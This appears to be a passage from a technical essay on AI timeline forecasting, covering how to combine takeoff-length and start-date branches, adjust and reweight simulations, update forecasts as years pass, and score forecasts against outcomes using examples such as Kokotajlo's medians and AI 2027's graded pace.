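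If there is room for only one sentence, it is better to give probabilities for two or three dates than a median. In 2021, Lifland gave roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. Readers can tell from these figures that he put a third of the probability on after 2100 or never, which they couldn't tell from the 2060 median alone. For the running example, the sentence would be: "There is a 40% chance of arrival within five years, a 63% chance within ten, and a 10% chance that it never happens."

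## Building mixtures for the length of takeoff

A forecast of when takeoff will end needs a start date and a length, and each branch must supply both. In a simulation, a single run should produce both, so the settings that put Automated Coder in 2028 also determine how long that run takes to reach TED-AI or superintelligence. If the forecaster draws the date from one distribution and the length from another, the output will include combinations that don't belong to any branch.

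### Why medians don't add

Suppose three cases are equally likely: takeoff starts in year 1 and lasts 6 years, starts in year 3 and lasts 1 year, or starts in year 8 and lasts 2 years. The three takeoffs end in years 7, 4 and 10, so the median end is year 7. Adding the median length of 2 years to the median start of year 3 gives year 5, and takeoff doesn't end then in any of the cases.

The table pairs the same starts and lengths in different ways.

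| Pairing | End years | Median end | Chance of ending by year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4, 7, 10 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Earliest start with shortest takeoff | 2, 5, 14 | 5 | 2/3 |
| Earliest start with longest takeoff | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 1/3 |

The mean start plus the mean length always equals the mean end. In every row, the mean start is year 4, the mean length is 3 years, and the mean end is year 7. Medians are only sure to add this way when earlier starts always go with shorter takeoffs, as in the second row. Subtracting medians can also give the wrong length. In the original example, the median end minus the median start is 4 years, but the median length is 2 years.

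A forecast with a single pace factor is like the second row. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, so the same factor delays the start of takeoff and lengthens it from one year to about a year and a half. Using one factor for both works only if whatever slowed progress in 2025 also slows takeoff, when AIs would be doing most of the research.

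### Do early starts mean fast takeoffs?

The takeoff part of the AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on whether each doubling of the speedup from AI research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, five doublings take 1.4 years. If each later one instead takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take 3.7 years.

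According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better research taste alone would make each doubling faster than the last in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. In 17% of simulations, each doubling would take less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, and this share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The share rises partly because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. The modellers also specified a correlation between how fast AIs improve at coding and how fast they improve at research taste, so part of the link between an early superhuman coder and a fast takeoff is an assumption.

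Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right. He suggests that takeoff might be extremely fast if it starts late, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. The first methods to reach the milestone might also use compute inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. If he is right, the end date is less uncertain than the model implies, because a faster takeoff would partly offset a late start.

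New evidence can also change both quantities. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress as strong evidence that AI research will be automated soon and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but he updates only slightly on the second because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back later.

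The third stage matters more to people who doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration. If AI labour contributed little, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which is evidence that research effort produces larger gains than expected. This reasoning links the two forecasts more carefully than moving every later milestone by the same number of months.

The link could still be weak if takeoff depends on skills that matter less for automating code. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of research taste, judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale and judging whether the measured gain is really valuable. The second is harder to train because there is no quick, reliable score for it. The model predicts TED-AI in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of the rate of the first, and in June 2027 if the rates are equal. A forecaster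 unsure about those rates could use two takeoff branches with nearly the same start date and very different lengths.

### Halstead's adjustments

Takeoff length here means the time from AC to TED-AI. Brendan Halstead made his August 2026 forecast by adjusting the AI Futures Project's joint simulations by hand. The AC dates in those simulations come from a weighted mixture of three methods. Halstead made three changes, which the AI Futures Project describes in its update.

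Halstead first sets a maximum length for takeoff. For each simulation, he draws a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal probability. If TED-AI would arrive later than the AC date plus the limit, he changes its arrival to that date. He does this because the model leaves out AIs that improve chip design or greatly speed up chip production. Halstead thinks including them would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

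He also gives each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months. Real AI research has many steps that have to happen in order, and an idealised model can easily miss some of them. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, the group's own model until recently didn't account for the time needed to retrain AIs with new algorithms. Such omissions matter most in short takeoffs, since an extra two months barely affects one that lasts five years.

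Finally, Halstead reweights the simulations to match his own, less confident view of when AC will arrive. A rough version with three periods shows how this works:

| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight on each simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | About 20% | 20% | About 1 |
| 2035 or later, or never | About 10% | 20% | About 2 |

Each weight is the desired probability divided by the model's probability. Reweighting keeps each simulation's start date paired with its takeoff length, so it changes the takeoff forecast too. Suppose takeoff lasts less than two years in 60% of the early simulations, 40% of the middle ones and 20% of the late ones. The overall chance of a takeoff that short falls from 52% to 48%. If Halstead had drawn new AC dates separately from the old takeoff lengths, the chance would have stayed at 52%.

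However, reweighting also keeps any mistake in how the model relates start dates to takeoff lengths. If Kokotajlo's suspicion about late starts is correct, giving more weight to simulations with late starts makes takeoff look slower when it should look faster.

Heavy reweighting can also leave the forecast dependent on a few unusual simulations. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched their estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. With Kokotajlo's parameters, that would leave fewer than 4% of them. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the forecast later, because it implied that the speedup was growing more slowly than in most of those simulations. The takeoff lengths in such a small group depend heavily on parts of the model that the new evidence didn't test.

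### Peaks that come from the method

Halstead's limits give many simulations exactly the same takeoff length. A quarter of takeoffs that would have lasted more than two years now last exactly two, and the same happens at five and ten years. A quarter of those that would have lasted less than six months now last exactly six months.

The next table applies his rules to an invented lognormal takeoff with a median of two years and a sigma of 1.

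| Takeoff length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Exactly 6 months | 0% | 2.1% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Exactly 2 years | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 to 5 years | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| Exactly 5 years | 0% | 4.5% |
| 5 to 10 years | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Exactly 10 years | 0% | 1.3% |
| Over 10 years | 5.4% | 1.3% |

About a fifth of the probability is now on four exact lengths. In a histogram with monthly columns, the column containing two years would hold about 14%, while its neighbours would hold less than 2% each. This peak is there only because Halstead chose a round number, so it isn't evidence that something in AI development makes a two-year takeoff especially likely.

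The peaks are easy to miss in a graph of TED-AI dates, because adding a two-year takeoff to many different AC dates spreads them out, so users of such a model should plot takeoff lengths separately. The simplest fix is to draw the limit on takeoff length from a continuous range, such as 2 to 20 years, so that no single length gets a large share. Modeling chip production directly would be better, because it would also shorten three-year and forty-year takeoffs to different lengths instead of cutting both to two years.

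The maximum also reduces the chance of a long takeoff by less than Halstead's reason for it suggests. Half of the simulations have no limit or a limit of ten years, so the chance of a takeoff longer than five years only halves. If the model gave 40%, the adjusted forecast would still give 20%, which is hard to call quite unlikely. However, the limits can also remove "never" almost by accident. If a simulation reaches AC and then stalls forever, the rule gives it a TED-AI date within ten years three times out of four. Automated chip production might well restart a stalled takeoff, but a forecaster should decide deliberately whether to assume that.

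Lifland allows for the same missing hardware feedback by changing the probabilities directly. He expects AI to automate chip research and production, and AI companies to move towards research that needs less compute once they have plenty of AI labour. Adjusting the overall probabilities of takeoff within one and three years avoids artificial peaks. But it doesn't specify which simulations should speed up, so Lifland would need another assumption to turn his start dates and takeoff lengths into an end date.

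### Interruptions during takeoff

The takeoff lengths in the August forecasts also don't account for wars, crashes and regulation, which have more time to happen in a slow takeoff. The table uses a constant hazard of 3% a year for such interruptions and an average delay of four years, and it counts only the first interruption.

| Uninterrupted length | Chance of interruption | Average added time |
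|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5% | 3 weeks |
| 2 years | 6% | 3 months |
| 6 years | 16% | 8 months |

Takeoffs lengthen by an average of 11–12% in every row, so slow takeoffs gain the most time. Most takeoffs gain nothing, however, and a few gain four years. If six-month and six-year takeoffs are equally likely, the overall chance of interruption is 9%, but more than nine in ten of the interrupted takeoffs are slow. Applying a 9% chance to both would overstate the fast takeoff's chance of interruption by a factor of six.

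As with arrival dates, faster progress could carry a higher risk of interruption each year. But for a six-month takeoff to have the same 16% chance of interruption as a six-year one, its yearly hazard would have to be 12 times as high, or 36%. Some disruptions also take time to arrange. A legislature that takes a year to pass a law can't interrupt a six-month takeoff unless it started work on the law before the takeoff began.

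If companies have agreed to pause when they reach AC, the chance that they keep the agreement doesn't depend on how many years takeoff would have lasted. So the forecaster should give that pause a fixed probability at the milestone, as with a technical dead end.

Disruptions before takeoff can also affect its length. Suppose a treaty stops AI research for five years but lets chip factories keep running. When research resumes, companies will have far more compute than they would have had at the same stage of research without the treaty, so takeoff could be faster. A war that destroys the factories might also delay AC by five years, but leave companies short of compute during takeoff. Takeoff could therefore start on the same date in both branches but need to be shortened in the treaty branch and lengthened in the war branch.

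Forecasters should also apply the limits before adding interruptions, because the limits describe how fast AI could progress if nothing intervened. A forecaster who adds a four-year interruption to a takeoff and then applies Halstead's two-year limit will delete the interruption.

### What takeoff models assume about shocks

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an influential compute-centric model, divides AI research and chip research into many tasks. It estimates the increase in effective compute needed for AIs to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. Automation adds to research labour, which makes software more efficient, and the efficiency gain multiplies training compute to give more effective compute. Epoch AI's GATE uses a similar method. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both models without mentioning wars, recessions or regulation. Its descriptions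 are only summaries, so a user should check both models' settings before adding a disruption branch.

Their dates have moved a lot without any such branch. Davidson's original parameters gave AGI in 2040, but updating the model for faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median parameters give 2034.

The AI Futures Model allows for slower growth in compute and staff. In August the group also began simulating the leading AI's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A user can therefore build a regulation branch by lowering compute partway through takeoff and seeing how much longer takeoff lasts. The user still has to supply the probability of the regulation.

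ronbodkin, whose model derives from that group's November work, assumes that compute grows about 180% a year whatever happens. The post defends this as reasonable over roughly two years "absent a market crash". That is a fair simplification for a short takeoff, but it is less safe for a slow one. When AIs can't accelerate progress through better research alone, takeoff depends more on new chips, so a crash is both more likely to happen before it ends and more damaging when it does.

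### Erdil's two figures

According to Patel's summary, in November 2026 Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50%.

Erdil's two numbers, a p20 just before 2029 and a p50 in 2040, shouldn't go on one curve because they are for different events. The first is for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI research so quickly that they make roughly ten years of progress in six months, without much more compute or real-world data. In the discussion, Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. The second is for full automation, which Patel doesn't define in the summary. It could mean automating AI research, all office work or every job. If it includes physical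 work, an explosion in 2028 might not lead to full automation for years, because the robots would still have to be built. Full automation could also arrive through decades of steady progress, without an explosion.

A joint forecast can connect the two events. Let a be the chance of full automation by 2040 if the explosion happens before 2029, and b the chance if it doesn't. Erdil's figures then require:

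0.2 × a + 0.8 × b = 0.5

If the explosion guarantees full automation by 2040, a is 100% and b is 37.5%. If it makes no difference, a and b are both 50%. Erdil's two figures fit both cases and don't determine the chance of full automation before 2029 in either.

The 11 years between Erdil's dates of 2029 and 2040 also aren't an estimate of takeoff length. He gives one event a 20% chance by 2029, while 2040 is his median for a different event, and many of the futures behind that median contain no explosion. To estimate a length from his views, a forecaster would have to ask him how long full automation would take after an explosion, and what he expects if there isn't one.

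## Updating and scoring a mixture as years pass

A forecast needs revising each year that the milestone doesn't arrive. The fast branches become less plausible, because arrival by now was likely under them, and the forecaster can calculate how much weight they should lose.

### When the milestone hasn't arrived

By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each branch's weight by the probability that branch gave to no arrival so far, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

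new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The table applies this to the running example after five years without arrival.

| Branch | Old weight | Chance of no arrival by year 5 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 32.8% | 0.197 | 33% |
| Disruption | 30% | 99.7% | 0.299 | 50% |
| Never | 10% | 100% | 0.100 | 17% |

The products sum to 0.596, the mixture's probability of no arrival by year 5. Within each branch, the forecaster also drops the dates that have passed and rescales the probabilities of the remaining dates.

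The new median is the date at which the original F equals (1 + F(t)) / 2, because half of the remaining probability lies before it. With F(5) at 0.404, the median moves from year 6.4 to year 13.0, the original forecast's 70.2% point. Since (1 + F(t)) / 2 is never below one half, the median can't move earlier if the forecaster learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived. The median of the baseline branch alone would also move later, but only from year 4 to year 6.5.

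| Years without arrival | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Median | Chance of arrival in the next five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | Year 6.4 | 40% |
| 3 | 52% | 36% | 12% | Year 8.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% | 17% | Year 13.0 | 37% |
| 10 | 5% | 68% | 27% | Year 18.8 | 32% |

The median can move later without the forecast becoming more pessimistic. Over the first three years, the median moves two years later, yet arrival within the next five years becomes more likely.

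The original forecast already allows for these revisions, so a forecaster who goes from a 63% chance of arrival by year 10 to 37% after five years without the milestone is still applying it. At the start, there is a 40% chance that the milestone arrives within five years and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case the probability of arrival by year 10 falls to 37%. The average of 100% and 37%, weighted by those chances, is the original 63%.

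Waiting does not necessarily narrow the forecast either. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could grow if the milestone starts to look further away, because the probability spreads over more years in the right tail. In the running example, the middle half of the distribution widens from 3.6–15.1 years at the start to 7.6–22.2 years after five years without arrival.

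Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) applied the same rule to the whole history of AI, updating on the failure to develop AGI by 2020. One extension of the model assigns weights to several ways of updating and revises those weights too. Another gives some probability to AGI being impossible. The paper's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%.

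### Evidence that a disruption has begun

Forecasters usually know more than whether the milestone has arrived. Suppose a clear stall in AI capabilities by year 5 has a 10% chance in the baseline scenario and a 75% chance in both the stagnation and "never" scenarios. If no stall has appeared by then, the forecaster multiplies the baseline weight by 0.9 and the other two by 0.25, then rescales all three to sum to 1.

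| Evidence at year 5 | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrival | 33% | 50% | 17% | Year 13.0 |
| No arrival and no stall | 64% | 27% | 9% | Year 8.1 |
| No arrival and a clear stall | 6% | 70% | 24% | Year 17.0 |

One observation reverses five years of drift and raises the baseline to slightly more than its original weight. The 10% has to apply to baseline futures in which the milestone hasn't arrived by year 5. These are slower than the average baseline future, so they would look more like a stall. A forecaster who forgets this will conclude too quickly that a disruption has begun.

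The absence of a stall is evidence only against disruptions that should have started by now. It gives little reason to lower the chance of a war in year 7. For shocks like that, the forecaster should recalculate the weight from the hazard rate and the remaining time.

### Kokotajlo's changing medians

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are a good test of how much drift matters in practice, because the AI Futures Project has published a dated list of his medians for AGI. He wasn't always forecasting exactly the same event. In November 2020, for example, he gave a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030. His listed median was 2029 in 2021 and early 2022, then 2027 from December 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI.

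| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument had convinced him |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | He had discussed timelines with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | The group had released a new model |
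| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Coding agents were improving faster than expected |

Drift can explain very little of the two-and-a-half-year move in Kokotajlo's median between April 2025 and January 2026. By the shortcut above, waiting moves the median past extra probability equal to half the chance that AGI would have arrived during the wait. If he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in those nine months, and about 10% a year around the median, drift would have moved the median by 2.5% divided by 10% a year, or three months. For drift to explain the whole move, he would have needed to give AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026, which contradicts a median of mid-2028.

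A forecaster's views can also change while their median stays at the same date. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for two years up to January 2025, although drift alone should have moved it later. Either evidence of faster progress offset the drift, or the change was too small to show after rounding to a whole year.

The dates moved later partly because of the new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The AI Futures Project attributed a significant part of that difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The group had changed how it interpreted the evidence, which would have moved the dates even if no time had passed.

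In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 as both the data and his estimates changed. The AI Futures Project switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon data, added three recently tested AI systems and reexamined the older results. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

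The effects of the two changes are hard to separate because they depend on which change the forecaster makes first. If a one-year horizon is ten doublings away, a three-year horizon is 11.6 doublings away, and changing both estimates cuts the wait from 64 months to 40. Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves 9 months if done first and 6 if done second. The forecaster can publish the order of the steps and the result after each one, so that readers can see how much of the change came from the data.

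The passage of time alone could not have moved the dates earlier, so the 2026 revisions must have come from changes in data, models or definitions. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, about two years earlier than in January, although the group had by then also made explicit that its forecasts assume no slowdown. Comparing the August date with the AGI median of December 2030 would overstate the change as three years, because AC comes before AGI.

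### When the evidence surprises the model

The November 2026 revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which gives the speedup of about 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used to select simulations from their model.

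With the 80% held fixed, METR's interval implies a speedup from AI of between 1.4 and 2.4. A forecaster can allow for this range by keeping all the simulations and weighting each by how well it fits the measurement. The simulations closest to 1.7 would still count most, but the result would depend less on a single uncertain number.

The model had also given such a large speedup less than a 4% chance, which is evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had put 90% on this model and 10% on "some other model", and thought another model would have given the speedup a 20% chance. Multiplying each weight by the chance of the speedup, using 4% for this model, gives 0.036 and 0.020, so the weight on "some other model" rises from 10% to 36%. Selecting simulations inside the old model leaves out this shift in weight. Lifland and colleagues later looked for reasons why the model had been wrong,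 but reached no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz thinks many people should have made their November updates months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored those statements. Apart from drift, forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they can, they should make it now. Kokotajlo's median moved later several times in 2025, and his dates moved earlier several times in 2026, but runs this short could easily be chance.

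### Two scoring rules

A good scoring rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome, or of the density if the outcome is an exact date, and higher scores are better. A forecast that gave the outcome zero probability scores minus infinity, so forecasters shouldn't report zero for a period just because none of their simulations landed in it.

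The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve. Let H(t) be 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 afterwards. The score is the area under the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

A lower CRPS is better, and its unit is years. If the forecast is a single date, the CRPS is the number of years the forecast was off by. Any weight on "never" keeps F below 1 forever and makes the area infinite, so the forecaster has to stop the integral at a horizon. The table uses a 40-year horizon and compares the running example with its baseline branch alone.

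| Outcome | Log score, mixture | Log score, baseline | CRPS, mixture | CRPS, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 4 | −2.1 | −1.6 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Arrival in year 15 | −3.9 | −6.4 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| No arrival within 40 years | −2.3 | −13.1 | 22.7 | 34.2 |

Log scores are comparable only within a row here, because the first two rows use densities and the last uses a probability.

In year 4, the mixture's log score is only 0.5 lower than the baseline's. This difference is −ln(0.6), the largest possible for a mixture that gives the baseline a weight of 0.6. The CRPS has no such limit, and it penalises the mixture heavily for the probability it put on distant dates. But the CRPS also rewards near misses, so a sharply peaked forecast that is off by a month can get a terrible log score and an excellent CRPS. The log score is more useful for comparing weights on branches.

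### Why one arrival can't test a weight

Suppose one forecaster gave the baseline 60% and another gave it 90%, with the same dates inside each branch. If the milestone arrives in year 4, the second forecaster will have given that date about 1.5 times as much probability as the first, which is weak evidence in the second forecaster's favour. If 60% is the right weight, it would take around ten independent forecasts of this kind to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1, but the first arrival of AGI will provide only one.

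A conditional forecast is void if its condition fails. If governments impose a moratorium in 2027, Lifland's August median for AC, January 2030, will be neither right nor wrong. A forecast with a vague condition is especially hard to score, because a forecaster whose date has passed can nearly always point to a non-technical delay. Forecasters should therefore specify in advance what would void the forecast and who will decide.

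A forecast can still be scored on the period before its condition failed. If a moratorium begins in year 3 of the running example, the baseline had given a 72% chance that the milestone would not arrive by then, and a slower forecast that gave 90% should score slightly better. But the comparison is fair only if the moratorium was unrelated to how close the milestone was. Governments are more likely to stop AI development when it appears close to something dangerous, and in that case voiding the forecast removes cases in which the fast forecasters were about to be right.

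### Questions with earlier answers

The forecaster can ask separately about each disruption, with a deadline of a year or two, such as whether a blockade will cut Taiwan's chip exports or whether a major government will require a licence for large training runs. These questions test the hazard rates behind the weights, but each year without a disruption provides little evidence. Ten years without a war would favour an estimate of 1% annual risk over one of 3% by only about 1.2 to 1. Questions about warning signs, such as a draft law or a fall in spending on data centres, resolve more often, and the forecaster can use the answers to update the branch weights directly.

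Progress inside the baseline is easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticises the forecast for being imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. With intermediate predictions, readers could start testing the forecast well before 2027.

However, short-term accuracy may not identify the best long-term forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the short-run questions from a large 2022 tournament on existential risk. Superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but no better than simple algorithms. Those scores give little reason to prefer either group's weights on distant scenarios.

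### Grading the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains dozens of intermediate predictions, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded those for 2025. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it was moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, but the individual results varied enormously:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
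- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.

The result also depends on how the graders average. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure.

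A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90% in August. New data explain some of the increase. But the group had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and removing a prediction that missed as badly as the one on SWE-bench would raise the average even if the pace of progress hadn't changed. The group thought the scenario's section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. At a pace of 70–90%, however, those events would not be due until late summer 2026 to early 2027.

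Kokotajlo also uses the pace to forecast AC, which would arrive in mid-2027 if the pace stayed at 75% and in early 2028 if it stayed at 60%. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay progress somewhat, before counting any speedup from AI.

*AI 2027* sets its scenario's dates earlier than the team's median forecasts, so the team expected a pace below 100%, and such a pace doesn't mean that their forecast was badly calibrated. A fairer test would compare actual progress with the full range of the model's simulations. The grading also provides almost no evidence about disruption weights, because there was no major interruption to AI development in 2025 or 2026.

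### Most forecasters were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

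| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

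The pattern has exceptions. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. The predictions for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were also much closer. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low on two other tests, by about 13 points on computer use and 20 points on cybersecurity.

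Todd's evidence is still a good reason to move a baseline earlier if that baseline relies on forecasts from 2024 or early 2025. It is less useful for ranking forecasters, because the measures tend to rise together. A group that underestimated the general trend would miss on most of them at once, so ten misses may be little more informative than one. Todd also mostly compares central estimates with results, which can't show whether a forecaster's full distribution was reasonable. Underestimating benchmark progress doesn't show that someone gave too much weight to war or regulation, so a forecaster who learns from these results should change the dates inside the baseline before changing the other branches.

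Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts were too low. His halfway numbers matched neither trend, whereas a mixture would have kept the faster trend as a separate branch with substantial weight.
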